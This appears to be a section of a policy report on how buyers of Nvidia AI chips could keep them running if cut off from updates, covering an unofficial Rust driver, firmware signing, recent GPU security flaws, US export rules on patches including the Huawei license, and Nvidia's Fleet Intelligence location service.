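A more independent attempt, nvdriver, appeared at the end of November 2026. Its developers used AI tools to work out how Nvidia's driver behaves and to write a replacement. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) explains that nvdriver replaces only nvidia.ko, the main kernel module, so existing CUDA programs run without changes. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, which is based on a reading of the code, adds that the driver still takes its firmware from Nvidia's release 580.

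The project lists nine generations of chips as supported, up to Nvidia's newest, Rubin. The developers had tested their code on a real chip for only one generation, that of the V100 from 2017. For the other eight, they had compared it with Nvidia's code in an emulator. OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026) reports that nvdriver passed all 77 of the project's CUDA tests on a server with eight V100s.

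The V100 belongs to the last generation before the GSP. The first reported results on newer chips were much worse. One user got CUDA working on an RTX 3090, although some transfers between cards froze the machine. The GSP firmware never started on two other cards, from the Turing and Ada generations. A second release on December 1 extended the startup code to more generations, so these results may already be out of date.

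In benchmarks on the V100, nvdriver, which controls the hardware directly, achieved 26.8% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's own driver, almost entirely because it runs the memory at 1,107 MHz instead of 877.5 MHz. InsiderLLM points out that this speed exceeds the card's rating, and at least one other V100 hung or produced invalid numbers at it.

The project also removes the license checks for vGPUs. If this worked on current chips, a country in Russia's position in 2022 could keep dividing its chips into vGPUs after Nvidia refused to renew the licenses. The early hardware reports that InsiderLLM collected don't cover this feature, so for now this is only a possibility. It still matters because the project suggests that AI has made reverse engineering much faster. Work that took Nouveau's volunteers years may soon take a small team weeks. But faster reverse engineering doesn't get around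 the signature, because reading Nvidia's code doesn't reveal the signing key.

### A kernel driver does not replace CUDA

All three projects replace the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system. An AI program also needs CUDA, and nvdriver uses Nvidia's copy. Gu and colleagues could observe the closed CUDA runtime and the driver portion beneath it only indirectly, by loading modified libraries alongside them. Their survey of how data moves between server and chip therefore lists the security of the CUDA path as unknown.

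Nova's developers treat this layer as a separate subject. One session of their workshop covered CUDA and two alternatives, Vulkan and Rusticl. Vulkan is a graphics standard that can also be used for general calculations, and Rusticl is an open implementation of OpenCL, a programming standard that rivals CUDA. Programs written for CUDA don't run on either without changes, and neither has a collection of tuned AI routines comparable to CUDA's.

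The obstacle to replacing CUDA libraries is the amount of work, since the chip doesn't check their signatures. The RTX 3090 user ran a patched copy of one to make transfers between cards work. A determined group could write replacements for the routines it needs most, and AI tools may make this much faster too. The group would then have to keep updating them for new models and chips.

A ministry that owns H100s and loses access to all Nvidia software in January 2027 would still have its last complete release. If a new version of Linux broke the kernel modules in 2028, the ministry's engineers could repair them from the public source, and they could fix security flaws in the modules the same way. If the flaw were in the GSP firmware, they could only keep attackers away from it, for example by no longer renting the machines to strangers. If a new AI program needed a newer CUDA, they would have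 to do without the program or rewrite part of it.

### How AMD compares

AMD's software is much more open. Its kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of Linux and serves both graphics and AI work. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is also mostly open source, including the compiler and most of the libraries for AI arithmetic. An owner who lost contact with AMD could repair almost any software between the AI program and the firmware, or use other people's repairs.

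AMD's firmware is as closed to the owner as Nvidia's. AMD distributes most of it without source code. A security processor inside the chip, the PSP, checks the firmware files and loads them onto the smaller processors that schedule work and manage power. A customer who wanted to correct an error in the scheduling firmware would need AMD to sign the corrected version.

AMD's advantage is therefore largest during the gradual decline that follows a cut-off. Neither company's customers can repair the firmware, but AMD's could keep adapting its programming platform, ROCm, to new AI models for years. Nvidia's customers could do this only by replacing CUDA piece by piece. The advantage is smaller for a country without engineers who know the code, and moving programs from CUDA to ROCm takes work beforehand.

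| Component | Source available | Owner can modify it | Chip runs the modified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia boot code in read-only memory | No | No | No |
| Nvidia GSP firmware | No | Only by altering the finished file | No |
| Nvidia open kernel modules | Yes | Yes | Yes, with GSP firmware from the same release |
| Nouveau and Nova | Yes | Yes | Yes, with Nvidia firmware that fits the driver |
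| CUDA runtime and user-space driver | No | Only by altering the finished files | Yes |
| AMD kernel driver | Yes | Yes | Yes, with AMD's firmware |
| AMD ROCm | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| AMD firmware | Mostly no | Only by altering the finished files | No |

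## Security patches and driver downloads: what happens when they stop

A customer who loses access to Nvidia's updates still has working chips, but every security bulletin adds to the publicly known flaws in the chips' software. The customer can deal with some of these flaws without help, but not those in the signed firmware.

### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

Researchers who find a flaw in a vendor's software normally report it privately, so that the vendor can prepare a patch before attackers learn of it. Nvidia gives the flaw a severity score from 0 to 10 and a number in CVE, a public catalog of security flaws. It then publishes a bulletin listing the affected and patched versions.

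A patch sometimes comes out before the vendor discloses the flaws it fixes. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users*, a driver from April 28, 2026 already contained the fixes for flaws that Nvidia disclosed only in May, so customers who had updated promptly were already protected. Nvidia's bulletin covered 14 flaws, the worst with a severity score of 8.8. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* explains that an attacker could use that flaw to run code, gain higher privileges, steal data or crash the system.

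Other organizations then pass the warning on. OSG (2026), a network of shared research clusters, rated the May flaws as high risk for its members. The UAE government's Cyber Security Council issued an advisory on the same patches, and Dell told buyers of its computers about Nvidia's January fixes in *DSA-2026-015*. All three were passing on patches that Nvidia had written.

Operators have to install the patch themselves. On a large cluster, they must stop the programs that use the chips, replace the driver on every server and check that the models still run. At air-gapped sites, they also have to carry the files in by hand. In a post on Nvidia's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a contractor describes an air-gapped site at a financial company with 11 servers, 55 Nvidia chips, five different driver versions and no support contract with Nvidia. The contractor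 had asked Dell about the 8.8 flaw, and Dell had referred the question to Nvidia. Since an attacker would already need access to the machine, the contractor asked whether the site had to patch at all.

Many operators are slow to patch even when updates are available to them. heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* lists the driver versions that contained Nvidia's fixes from autumn 2025. Eight of the 11 servers in the forum post were still running older drivers after the May 2026 bulletin, so cutting off their updates would have made little immediate difference.

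### The Container Toolkit flaw

Cloud companies often run their customers' programs in containers. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the server's operating system with other containers. Nvidia's Container Toolkit connects containers to the driver and the chip.

In May 2025 the security company Wiz told Nvidia about a flaw in the toolkit through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious container could break out and take full control of the server. On a shared server, the attacker could read or change every other customer's data and models. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, had a severity score of 9.0. It affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, though versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable only in one mode. It also affected Nvidia's GPU Operator, which manages chips across a cluster, up to version 25.3.1.

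Nvidia published its bulletin on July 15, 59 days after the report. Three days later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known attacks but rated the flaw's possible technical impact as total (MITRE, 2025).

Nvidia fully fixed the flaw in a new version of the toolkit. Operators who couldn't upgrade at once could switch off the one feature that contained the flaw by changing a line in a configuration file. The toolkit's source code is also public, and the chip doesn't check the toolkit's signature, so a competent outsider could have written a patch too. A customer cut off in June 2025 could therefore have protected itself in July, if it heard about the flaw and had someone who understood the bulletin. The customer would have been much worse off if the same flaw had been in the GSP firmware.

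Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the toolkit the year before, concludes that containers are a weak barrier between customers and recommends a stronger one, such as virtual machines. If customers share a chip, following this advice means using the vGPU software, which needs licenses and has serious flaws of its own. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that the worst flaw Nvidia disclosed in September 2026, with a score of 9.9, was in the program that divides a chip among virtual machines on Linux. An operator can avoid both problems by giving each virtual machine a whole chip, but can then serve fewer customers.

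### GPUHammer and the cost of error correction

*GPUHammer* (2025), a University of Toronto paper, showed that an Nvidia card is vulnerable to Rowhammer, a fault in the memory itself. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge, in closely packed rows. If a program reads the same rows often enough, it can disturb the charge in a neighboring row and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Researchers have known about this effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

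The researchers tested three GPU models for 30 hours on each of four memory banks. The RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory that cloud companies also rent out, had eight changed bits, with at least one in every bank. The A100 and a laptop RTX 3080 had none. By changing just one bit, the researchers reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%.

Nvidia can't repair the memory cells of a card it has already sold. The defense is error correction (ECC), which stores extra information so that the card can detect and undo a changed bit. The A6000 already has ECC, so the operator can turn it on without needing anything new from Nvidia. ECC slows the card by up to 10% and takes about 6% of its memory, or roughly 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes.

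Some operators leave error correction off because of this drawback. *GPUBreach* (2026) found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it disabled by default. The paper also made the attack more dangerous by using changed bits to gain higher privileges on the machine instead of only damaging a model. In September 2026, *GPUThor* extended the attack to cards with error correction switched on, so the setting is no longer a complete defense.

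Operators can still refuse to let strangers share a card, but that also costs money. Nvidia might be able to make the attack harder by changing how the firmware manages memory, but customers would then need a newly signed file. Operators could handle the problem alone at first, but they may eventually need the vendor's help.

These attacks matter less for a typical national AI data center. They work on GDDR6, the memory used in workstation cards, while chips such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory. As of May 2026, *GPUBreach* reported no known demonstration of an attack on that memory. But the paper also notes that Nvidia's security notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected.

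### A cluster frozen in late 2025

Nvidia's bulletins from the past twelve months disclosed 133 flaws, a rough measure of what a cut-off customer would miss. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists five from the January 2026 bulletin for Nvidia's display drivers, which despite their name include those for data center chips. The May bulletin added 14. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports another 114 disclosed on September 30, of which 98 were in the drivers and their firmware and 16 in the vGPU software.

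Suppose an operator installed driver 580.105.08 in late 2025 and then lost all access to updates. That version included the autumn 2025 fixes, so the operator started out fully patched. By mid-2026 Nvidia had updated the same series to version 580.167.08, and by December the operator's software would have had up to 133 publicly known flaws.

Fewer of these flaws affect any one cluster. Some exist only on Windows, and some may be in code that Nvidia added after the version the operator runs. A Linux cluster that doesn't divide its chips can ignore the 16 vGPU flaws from September, which leaves at most 117. But the count excludes separate products such as the Container Toolkit, and Nvidia may have disclosed further driver flaws outside these three bulletins.

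The severity of the flaws matters more than their number. HardverFokusz.hu divides the September flaws into one critical, 76 high and 37 medium. For the drivers alone, Security NEXT counts 63 high and 35 medium, so the critical flaw was in the vGPU software. The operator's engineers could copy Nvidia's fixes for the open kernel modules from the public source code, but not its fixes for the firmware. For a cut-off customer, the most important figure is how many of the 98 driver flaws are in the open modules and how many are in the firmware, and neither outlet reports it.

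### How long Nvidia supports its software

Every customer eventually loses updates, even one on good terms with Nvidia and the US government. Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle* describes three kinds of driver branch, each a series of releases that Nvidia maintains together. New feature branches are for early adopters, with no promised support period. Production branches get quarterly fixes for one year. Long-term branches get them for three years, but only "on a reasonable effort basis." The end dates below come from Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*.

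| Driver branch | Type | End of support |
|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term | June 2026 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 |
| R580 | Long-term | June 2028 |

An operator still on R535 had therefore been without support for three months when Nvidia disclosed the 114 flaws in September. Four of the servers in the forum post ran this branch. Operators can fix this by moving to R580, which is free but takes planning and testing. A customer who had been cut off would face the same deadline with no newer branch to move to.

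Chips go out of support too. In July 2025 Nvidia confirmed that R580 would be the last driver branch for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. *Nvidia Volta and Older GPUs Will Be Deprecated Post 580 Driver Releases* (2025) adds that CUDA 12 is the last major version for these generations, which include the V100, a data center chip from 2017. The V100 still runs its existing programs as fast as before, but it can't run programs that require CUDA 13. Its owner must keep older versions of AI software, adapt the newer ones or buy newer chips.

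Nvidia still issues security-only drivers for these generations and plans to do so through 2028, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026). Notebookcheck had expected the security fixes to stop as soon as the next branch appeared. By the end of 2028, the V100 will have had about eleven years of security patches, far longer than an AI chip normally lasts.

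In an ordinary retirement, owners have time to prepare. V100 owners had almost three years' notice that security patches would end, and they can replace the chip when that happens. A customer cut off for political reasons could lose patches without warning in a chip's first year, and would probably be unable to buy a replacement.

### Blocked downloads in Russia

Intel stopped Russian users from downloading its drivers after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The downloads were available again by January 2023. In October 2024 Russian users couldn't download Nvidia's drivers for about a day. The block may have been an error, and users could get around it with a VPN, which makes a connection seem to come from another country.

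Neither episode was much of a test, because Nvidia's block was too short to leave anyone with outdated drivers and Intel lifted its own within a year. But they suggest why blocking downloads is much weaker than refusing to renew licenses, as Nvidia did in Russia in 2022. Each customer needs its own license, while the same driver file works for every customer. Once someone has copied that file to another website, the vendor can't withdraw it.

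Firmware signatures even help people who use unofficial copies of the driver. Such a copy could contain malicious code, but the chip's signature check would reject altered firmware. On Linux, the other parts of the driver don't have this protection. A careful operator would compare their hashes with those of an official copy, which requires help from only one customer abroad.

Blocking downloads affects large institutions more than individuals. A bank or ministry may have rules against installing software from unofficial sources, and it can't ask the vendor for help if the installation fails. Files that Nvidia gives only to registered customers, such as its vGPU software, are harder to find elsewhere than public drivers, though a single leak is enough to make them available.

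A vendor that wanted to keep updates from one country would have to change the files instead of the download page. It could, for example, make new firmware that works only on chips registered to approved customers. This did not happen in Russia, where the driver files stayed the same for everyone. Export rules determine whether a vendor may legally send updates to a restricted customer.

### Which sites need patches most

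Most of the flaws described so far are useful only to someone who can already run a program on the server, so the best predictor of the danger is who can do that.

| Type of site | Who can run programs on the chips | Danger without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Public cloud with shared servers | Any paying customer | High, since one customer can attack the others |
| University or research cluster | Hundreds or thousands of known users | Fairly high, since attackers can steal a user's password |
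| Government chatbot | The operator's staff, while the public sends only text | Moderate, mainly from flaws in the software that receives requests |
| Air-gapped cluster with one team | A few trusted people | Low, mainly from infected files that staff bring in |

After the discovery of a flaw like the one Wiz found, a cloud company that rents out containers has to stop sharing servers between customers until it has a patch or workaround, or accept that any customer might read the others' data. This makes a cut-off particularly damaging for a national data center that wants to rent capacity to local companies. It could still give each customer a whole server, but small companies might not be able to afford one.

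A government chatbot is safer because its users can't choose what runs on the chip, but they can still send text designed to exploit a flaw in the software that answers requests. OSG's warning in May mentioned patches for two Nvidia products of this kind, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM, as well as for the driver.

The air-gapped team may be reasonable to stay on an old driver for a year or two, and the contractor on Nvidia's forum was right to ask whether patching was worth the trouble. But Wiz warns that the container attack it describes can work even on a server that can't be reached from the internet, because the attack comes inside the container. An employee who downloads a popular AI package elsewhere and carries it in on a disk could bring in the attacker's code too.

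### PHP and the shrinking safe period

An unpatched system is fairly safe until someone works out how to exploit its flaws. AI is shortening the time this takes, and the clearest evidence so far comes from PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use.

In 2024 an outside audit pointed to one of two serious flaws in PHP. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the volunteers and developers who maintain the language hesitated because every possible fix risked breaking other people's software and nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to run code on a server. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. In August 2026 a review by AI companies showed that both flaws needed urgent attention.

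Amazon recorded an attempted attack on October 17 but couldn't tell whether it would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Four days later, PHP released patches for two flaws, both with severity scores of 9.2. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory." Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline the day the patches came out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down some supporting services until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

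Since PHP is free software, any website operator could install the fix as soon as it came out, whatever their government's relations with the United States. An operator cut off from Nvidia's updates in a similar emergency could also take its machines offline, but it would have no official patch to wait for.

PHP is an easier target than a chip's firmware because its source code is public and millions of servers that use it accept requests from strangers. Nvidia's firmware is closed, and an attacker usually has to get onto the server before attacking it. But closed code protects less than it used to, because attackers can look for flaws with AI tools like those nvdriver's developers used.

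Nvidia counted five flaws in January, 14 in May and 114 in September. AI-assisted searching could well explain much of this rise, though Security NEXT and HardverFokusz.hu give no reason for it. If so, more large bulletins will probably follow, and customers with access to updates will end up with safer software than before.

Each new patch increases the danger to customers who can't get it, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a driver, see what Nvidia changed and work out where the flaw was. This used to take skilled people days or weeks per flaw, but AI tools can do much of it faster and for many flaws at once. A shared cloud that loses its updates should plan to isolate its customers within days of the next serious security bulletin, while an air-gapped team can probably still take months to respond.

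## How US export rules treat updates: the Huawei license of 2019 and 2020

A vendor may need its own government's permission to patch a foreign customer's chips. The best-documented case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecom equipment. The US government restricted sales to Huawei in May 2019 but let American companies keep sending patches for Huawei's existing products for almost 15 months before withdrawing most of that permission. Today's rules for AI chips are less strict for customers in restricted countries. A vendor can usually keep sending them bug fixes for chips it sold lawfully, unless the government blacklists the customer by name or imposes sanctions like those on Russia.

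### What the Huawei license allowed

On May 16, 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, which names organizations it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. After that, anyone sending Huawei a product, program or technical document covered by US export rules needed a license, which the department would refuse by default. The requirement also applied to updates. Without a license, an American supplier that fixed the software of a component in Huawei's base stations couldn't send Huawei the fix, so Huawei couldn't pass it on to phone companies.

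Four days later the department softened the effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019), issued by the office that runs export controls, allowed four activities for 90 days:

- maintaining networks and equipment already in full operation, including with software updates and patches, under contracts signed by May 16
- supporting phones that were on the market by that date, again including updates and patches
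- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognized international bodies

In August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license and made its terms more precise. Updates could fix bugs and close security holes, but they could not "enhance the functional capacities" of the original software or equipment. A supplier could send a fix for a router that kept crashing, but not an upgrade that let the same router handle more traffic. The bureau also widened the phone permission to cover tablets, smart watches and home internet equipment. It dropped the permission for work on 5G standards, saying that existing rules already covered it.

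At first, the license required the American exporter to write a statement explaining why a delivery qualified. From August, Huawei had to sign a statement that named the items and promised US officials access to its records. One statement could cover repeated deliveries of the same item if the exporter logged each delivery.

The bureau extended the license five times, most recently in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2020) of May.

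| Notice published | License valid until | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2019 | August 19, 2019 | First 90 days |
| August 21, 2019 | November 18, 2019 | About three months |
| November 20, 2019 | February 16, 2020 | About three months |
| February 18, 2020 | April 1, 2020 | About six weeks |
| March 12, 2020 | May 15, 2020 | About six weeks |
| May 18, 2020 | August 13, 2020 | About three months |

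Four of the five extensions appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two or three days after the previous end date. At least two of these four took effect in time to avoid a gap. But a company preparing a patch for the following month often couldn't know whether it would still be allowed to send it.

In March 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether to keep extending the license. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) summarizes the 25 replies. All 13 from companies and trade associations supported the license, while the 12 from individuals and anonymous writers were hostile to Huawei and urged the government to end the license. One commenter warned that leaving millions of Huawei's customers without security updates would create "an enormous gap in security." Rural American phone companies also had reason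 to worry, since by one estimate as many as a quarter of them used Huawei equipment. Congress had authorized $1 billion to help them replace it.

The bureau let the license expire on August 13, 2020, saying it had only meant the license to give companies time to find other suppliers. Four days later it introduced a permanent but much narrower permission. White & Case's *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions*, a law firm's summary, quotes it as covering "information regarding security vulnerabilities." Anyone who found a flaw in Huawei's equipment could still tell Huawei about it, but the supplier of the faulty component would normally have needed a license to send the repaired software.

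The license probably lasted as long as it did partly because Americans depended on Huawei's networks. A foreign government whose AI data center serves only its own citizens would have fewer allies in Washington.

### Huawei's old and new phones

Huawei's phones ran Android, whose core is open source, so anyone can download, change and use it. But Google's own apps and services, such as the Play Store, Maps and the background functions that many other apps rely on, are proprietary, and a phone maker needs an agreement with Google to install them.

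Phones that Huawei had launched by May 16, 2019 kept Google's services, and the temporary license let Google continue supporting them. The license did not cover later models. The Mate 30, launched in September 2019, came without Google's apps, and Huawei had to offer its own app store instead.

Huawei could still use open-source Android on the new phones. The Bureau of Industry and Security had noted in August 2019 that US export rules don't cover information that is publicly available and can be shared without restriction, if it meets certain criteria. Huawei could build security fixes from Android's public code into its own updates, but it couldn't do the same for Google's closed services.

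When the license ended in August 2020, Google's apps on the older phones kept working. One likely reason is that the Entity List restricts exports to Huawei, not to the people who own its phones. Google can send app updates straight to a phone's owner, while system updates usually pass through Huawei.

Nvidia's open kernel modules are probably outside the export rules for the same reason as the core of Android, while CUDA is closer to Google's services. The GSP firmware is harder to classify because its source code is closed, but Nvidia lets others distribute the compiled files.

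### Updates for AI chips under the current rules

US export rules cover software and technical information as well as hardware. They also apply when someone abroad passes on an American item, so a distributor in Singapore that forwards an Nvidia driver to a Chinese customer must follow them.

The rules include license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without applying for a license. The one most relevant to updates is section 740.13, *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations. Paragraph (a) covers the minimum software needed to operate lawfully exported equipment, as long as the vendor sends finished code and not source code. Paragraph (c) covers updates that only correct errors, go only to the party that received the original software, and don't enhance what the software does.

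Section 740.2 of the eCFR, *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, removes most exceptions for advanced AI chips and related software going to China and many other countries. The same limits apply to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they operate. But exporters can still use the exception for replacement parts and paragraphs (a) and (c) of the exception that covers software corrections. A Chinese company that bought Nvidia's H200 chips under a US license can therefore normally receive corrections to the software that came with them. In 2020 the bureau turned down a request to make this software exception available for Huawei.

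A routine driver may not need an exception at all. Section 740.2 names categories of software related to advanced chips, and the Commerce Control List, the government's catalog of restricted items, defines them. Some mainly cover software for developing or producing chips, which would exclude a driver that only runs them. Others cover encryption, which a data center driver may contain. Software outside the catalog can go to most customers in China without a license.

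This uncertainty matters for a new driver that adds functions. The new version may need a license if the driver is in a controlled category; otherwise, Nvidia can probably send it without one. The uncertainty hardly matters for a pure bug fix, which Nvidia could send to a lawful customer in either case.

Section 740.13 doesn't define "functional capacities" either. A driver release often combines security fixes with faster routines or support for new chips, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether such a release only corrects errors. The vendor could avoid the problem by making a separate version with only the fixes, or ask the bureau for an advisory opinion. The same question applies to GSP firmware. Firmware source code doesn't qualify as operating software under paragraph (a), so a vendor might need a license to deposit it in escrow abroad.

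The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, current as of November 2026, explains that license exceptions mostly override restrictions based on the item and the country. They cover exports to a customer on the Entity List only where the list's rules say so, and the entries for Huawei's affiliates allow none. Even a one-line bug fix for those affiliates therefore needs a license if it is subject to US export rules. Telephone advice may not need one, since the Bureau said in 2019 that the Entity List doesn't restrict services unless they involve exporting a covered item.

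Countries under broad sanctions, such as Iran and North Korea, also lose these exceptions unless the rules for that country specifically restore one. The same applies to exports to Russia or Belarus that require a license under the sanctions on those countries. Under today's rules, Nvidia couldn't simply rely on the general exception to send Russian customers fixes for controlled software.

The bureau can also revoke any exception without notice, so a customer in a restricted country has permission to receive patches today but no assurance that it will last. The government can act quickly, as it did in 2025 when it told American suppliers of chip-design software to stop supplying China.

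### Conditions that continue after delivery

When the government licenses a sale, it can attach conditions that bind the parties long after the chips arrive, and General Prohibition Nine makes it an offense to break them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions that the United States set in January 2026 for selling H200 chips to China. The seller must identify the eventual users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. It must also certify that its total shipments to China won't exceed half of its equivalent shipments to American users.

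Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can check most of this once the chips are in China. A buyer can redirect the chips after import, and shell companies can hide who uses them.

None of these conditions directly addresses driver or firmware updates. But updates keep the vendor in contact with the customer, so they are a natural way to enforce the conditions. For example, a license could require the buyer to install a particular firmware version, or let the vendor withhold new versions until the buyer reports who uses the chips.

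### General Prohibition Ten

General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, use, store, finance or "otherwise service" an item if they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. No license exception applies. The rule covers smuggled chips and can also cover chips whose buyer broke a license condition after delivery.

The rule's text doesn't mention software updates, but Nvidia would take a serious legal risk if it sent firmware for a chip it knew someone had smuggled into China, since installing firmware is part of maintaining the chip. It is less clear whether a public download page counts as servicing. Nvidia normally doesn't know which chip a downloaded file is for, so it would usually lack the knowledge the rule requires.

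Support tickets and attestation, by contrast, can identify a particular chip. If Nvidia had shipped a chip to Malaysia and then received an attestation request for it from China, the company would have good reason to suspect a violation, and helping the customer after that would be much riskier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) suggests that the US government reads the rule broadly. It warns companies worldwide that merely using certain Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's, may be an offense, with penalties that can include imprisonment. The bureau saw "a high probability" that making such chips had required a US license, so it presumed a violation without proof about any particular chip. It promised not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip only to test what it can do.

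### A lawful purchase in a country that is later restricted

Suppose a company in an unrestricted country lawfully buys 1,000 Nvidia chips in 2026 and runs them on the R580 driver branch. In January 2027 the United States puts the country under the same chip restrictions as China. The table shows what Nvidia could then send the company if the United States restricts only the country, and what it could send if the United States also puts the company on the Entity List with terms like Huawei's.

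| What the customer needs | Only the country is restricted | The customer is also on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that only corrects errors | No license needed | License needed, probably refused |
| Another copy of the original driver and firmware | No license needed | License needed, probably refused |
| Driver that adds functions | Depends on the driver's category | License needed, probably refused |
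| Replacement for a failed part | Usually no license needed | License needed, probably refused |
| 1,000 more chips | License needed | License needed, probably refused |

The legality of the original sale protects this customer. Section 740.13 lets corrections go wherever the original software lawfully went, even if Nvidia couldn't make the same sale today. Nvidia plans to support R580 until June 2028, so the customer can expect about 17 months of patches, with a fairly secure legal basis for receiving them.

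After that the customer would have to move to a newer branch, which would almost certainly add functions. If Nvidia needed a license for the new driver and the government refused it, the customer would have to stay on R580 without further patches, as would a customer that Nvidia had cut off.

If the company resold 500 of the chips to a local university, the sale might need a US license. Even with a license, paragraph (c) wouldn't cover patches for the university, because it would not be the party that received the original software. The university might still get the minimum operating software under paragraph (a). If the company sold the chips without a required license, General Prohibition Ten would bar Nvidia from knowingly servicing them.

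These rules permit Nvidia to send updates but don't oblige it to. A vendor that isn't sure whether a driver qualifies may well stop sending updates sooner than the law requires, because sending the driver risks heavy penalties and withholding it may upset only one customer. A customer that wants patches after a change in US policy therefore also needs a contract that commits the vendor to supply whatever the law still allows.

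## Nvidia's location checks: from optional tool to condition of supply

Fleet Intelligence is a free Nvidia service that monitors AI chips in data centers and can show roughly where they are. Nvidia introduced it as an option in December 2025. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software can't switch a chip off, so a neocloud that refuses to install it should be able to keep using the chips it has. It would more likely lose access to new ones, though Nvidia hasn't said what the penalty is.

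### Eighteen months of pressure

In May 2025, members of Congress trying to stop chip smuggling to China introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are after export. Two months later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market. The regulator suspected that the chip might allow tracking and remote shutdown, according to TechInformed. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors, meaning hidden ways to access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

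By December 2025 Nvidia had software that could estimate which country a chip was in, and had shown it privately to customers. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, Nvidia planned to offer it as an option, starting with its Blackwell chips. In its own announcement that month, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and wrote mostly about temperatures, power use and faults. It also repeated that its chips had no kill switches or tracking hardware.

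The service became generally available under the name Fleet Intelligence in May 2026. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. The requirement for all non-US neoclouds followed at the end of the month, three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in the Senate about smuggling.

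In that announcement, Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Nvidia shipped chips with the combined computing power of almost three million H100s, so even if each monitored chip is as powerful as several H100s, the service still covers only a small part of one quarter's sales.

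### What the software collects

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background, on each server. The agent sends data over the internet to a service in Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it on a dashboard. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data on the server, its chips and their network connections, including power use, temperature, memory errors and how busy each chip is. It also checks which drivers, firmware and settings the server uses.

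The agent is read-only, so it can't change the server's configuration. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and a customer can write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. It doesn't collect the customer's models or documents. But months of data on how busy the chips are would show a good deal about a national data center, such as whether it is half idle or when its users start a large training run.

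Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Every day, or whenever the customer asks, the agent sends each chip's signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says the check confirms that a chip's configuration is "untampered with and up to date," but Nvidia sets the reference values, so it decides which configurations pass.

Support depends on the generation of the chip:

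| Generation | Example | Monitoring | Attestation in Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | No | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H20 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest systems | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence can't attest Hopper chips, so it has to rely on what the server's software reports. This matters because American prosecutors have brought smuggling cases over two of those chips, the H100 and H200. The same limit applies to the H20, the Hopper chip that Beijing complained about.

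### What network delay can prove

Both TechInformed and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) report that the tool estimates location partly from network delay. Nvidia hasn't explained its exact method, but the same physical limit applies to any tool that uses network delay.

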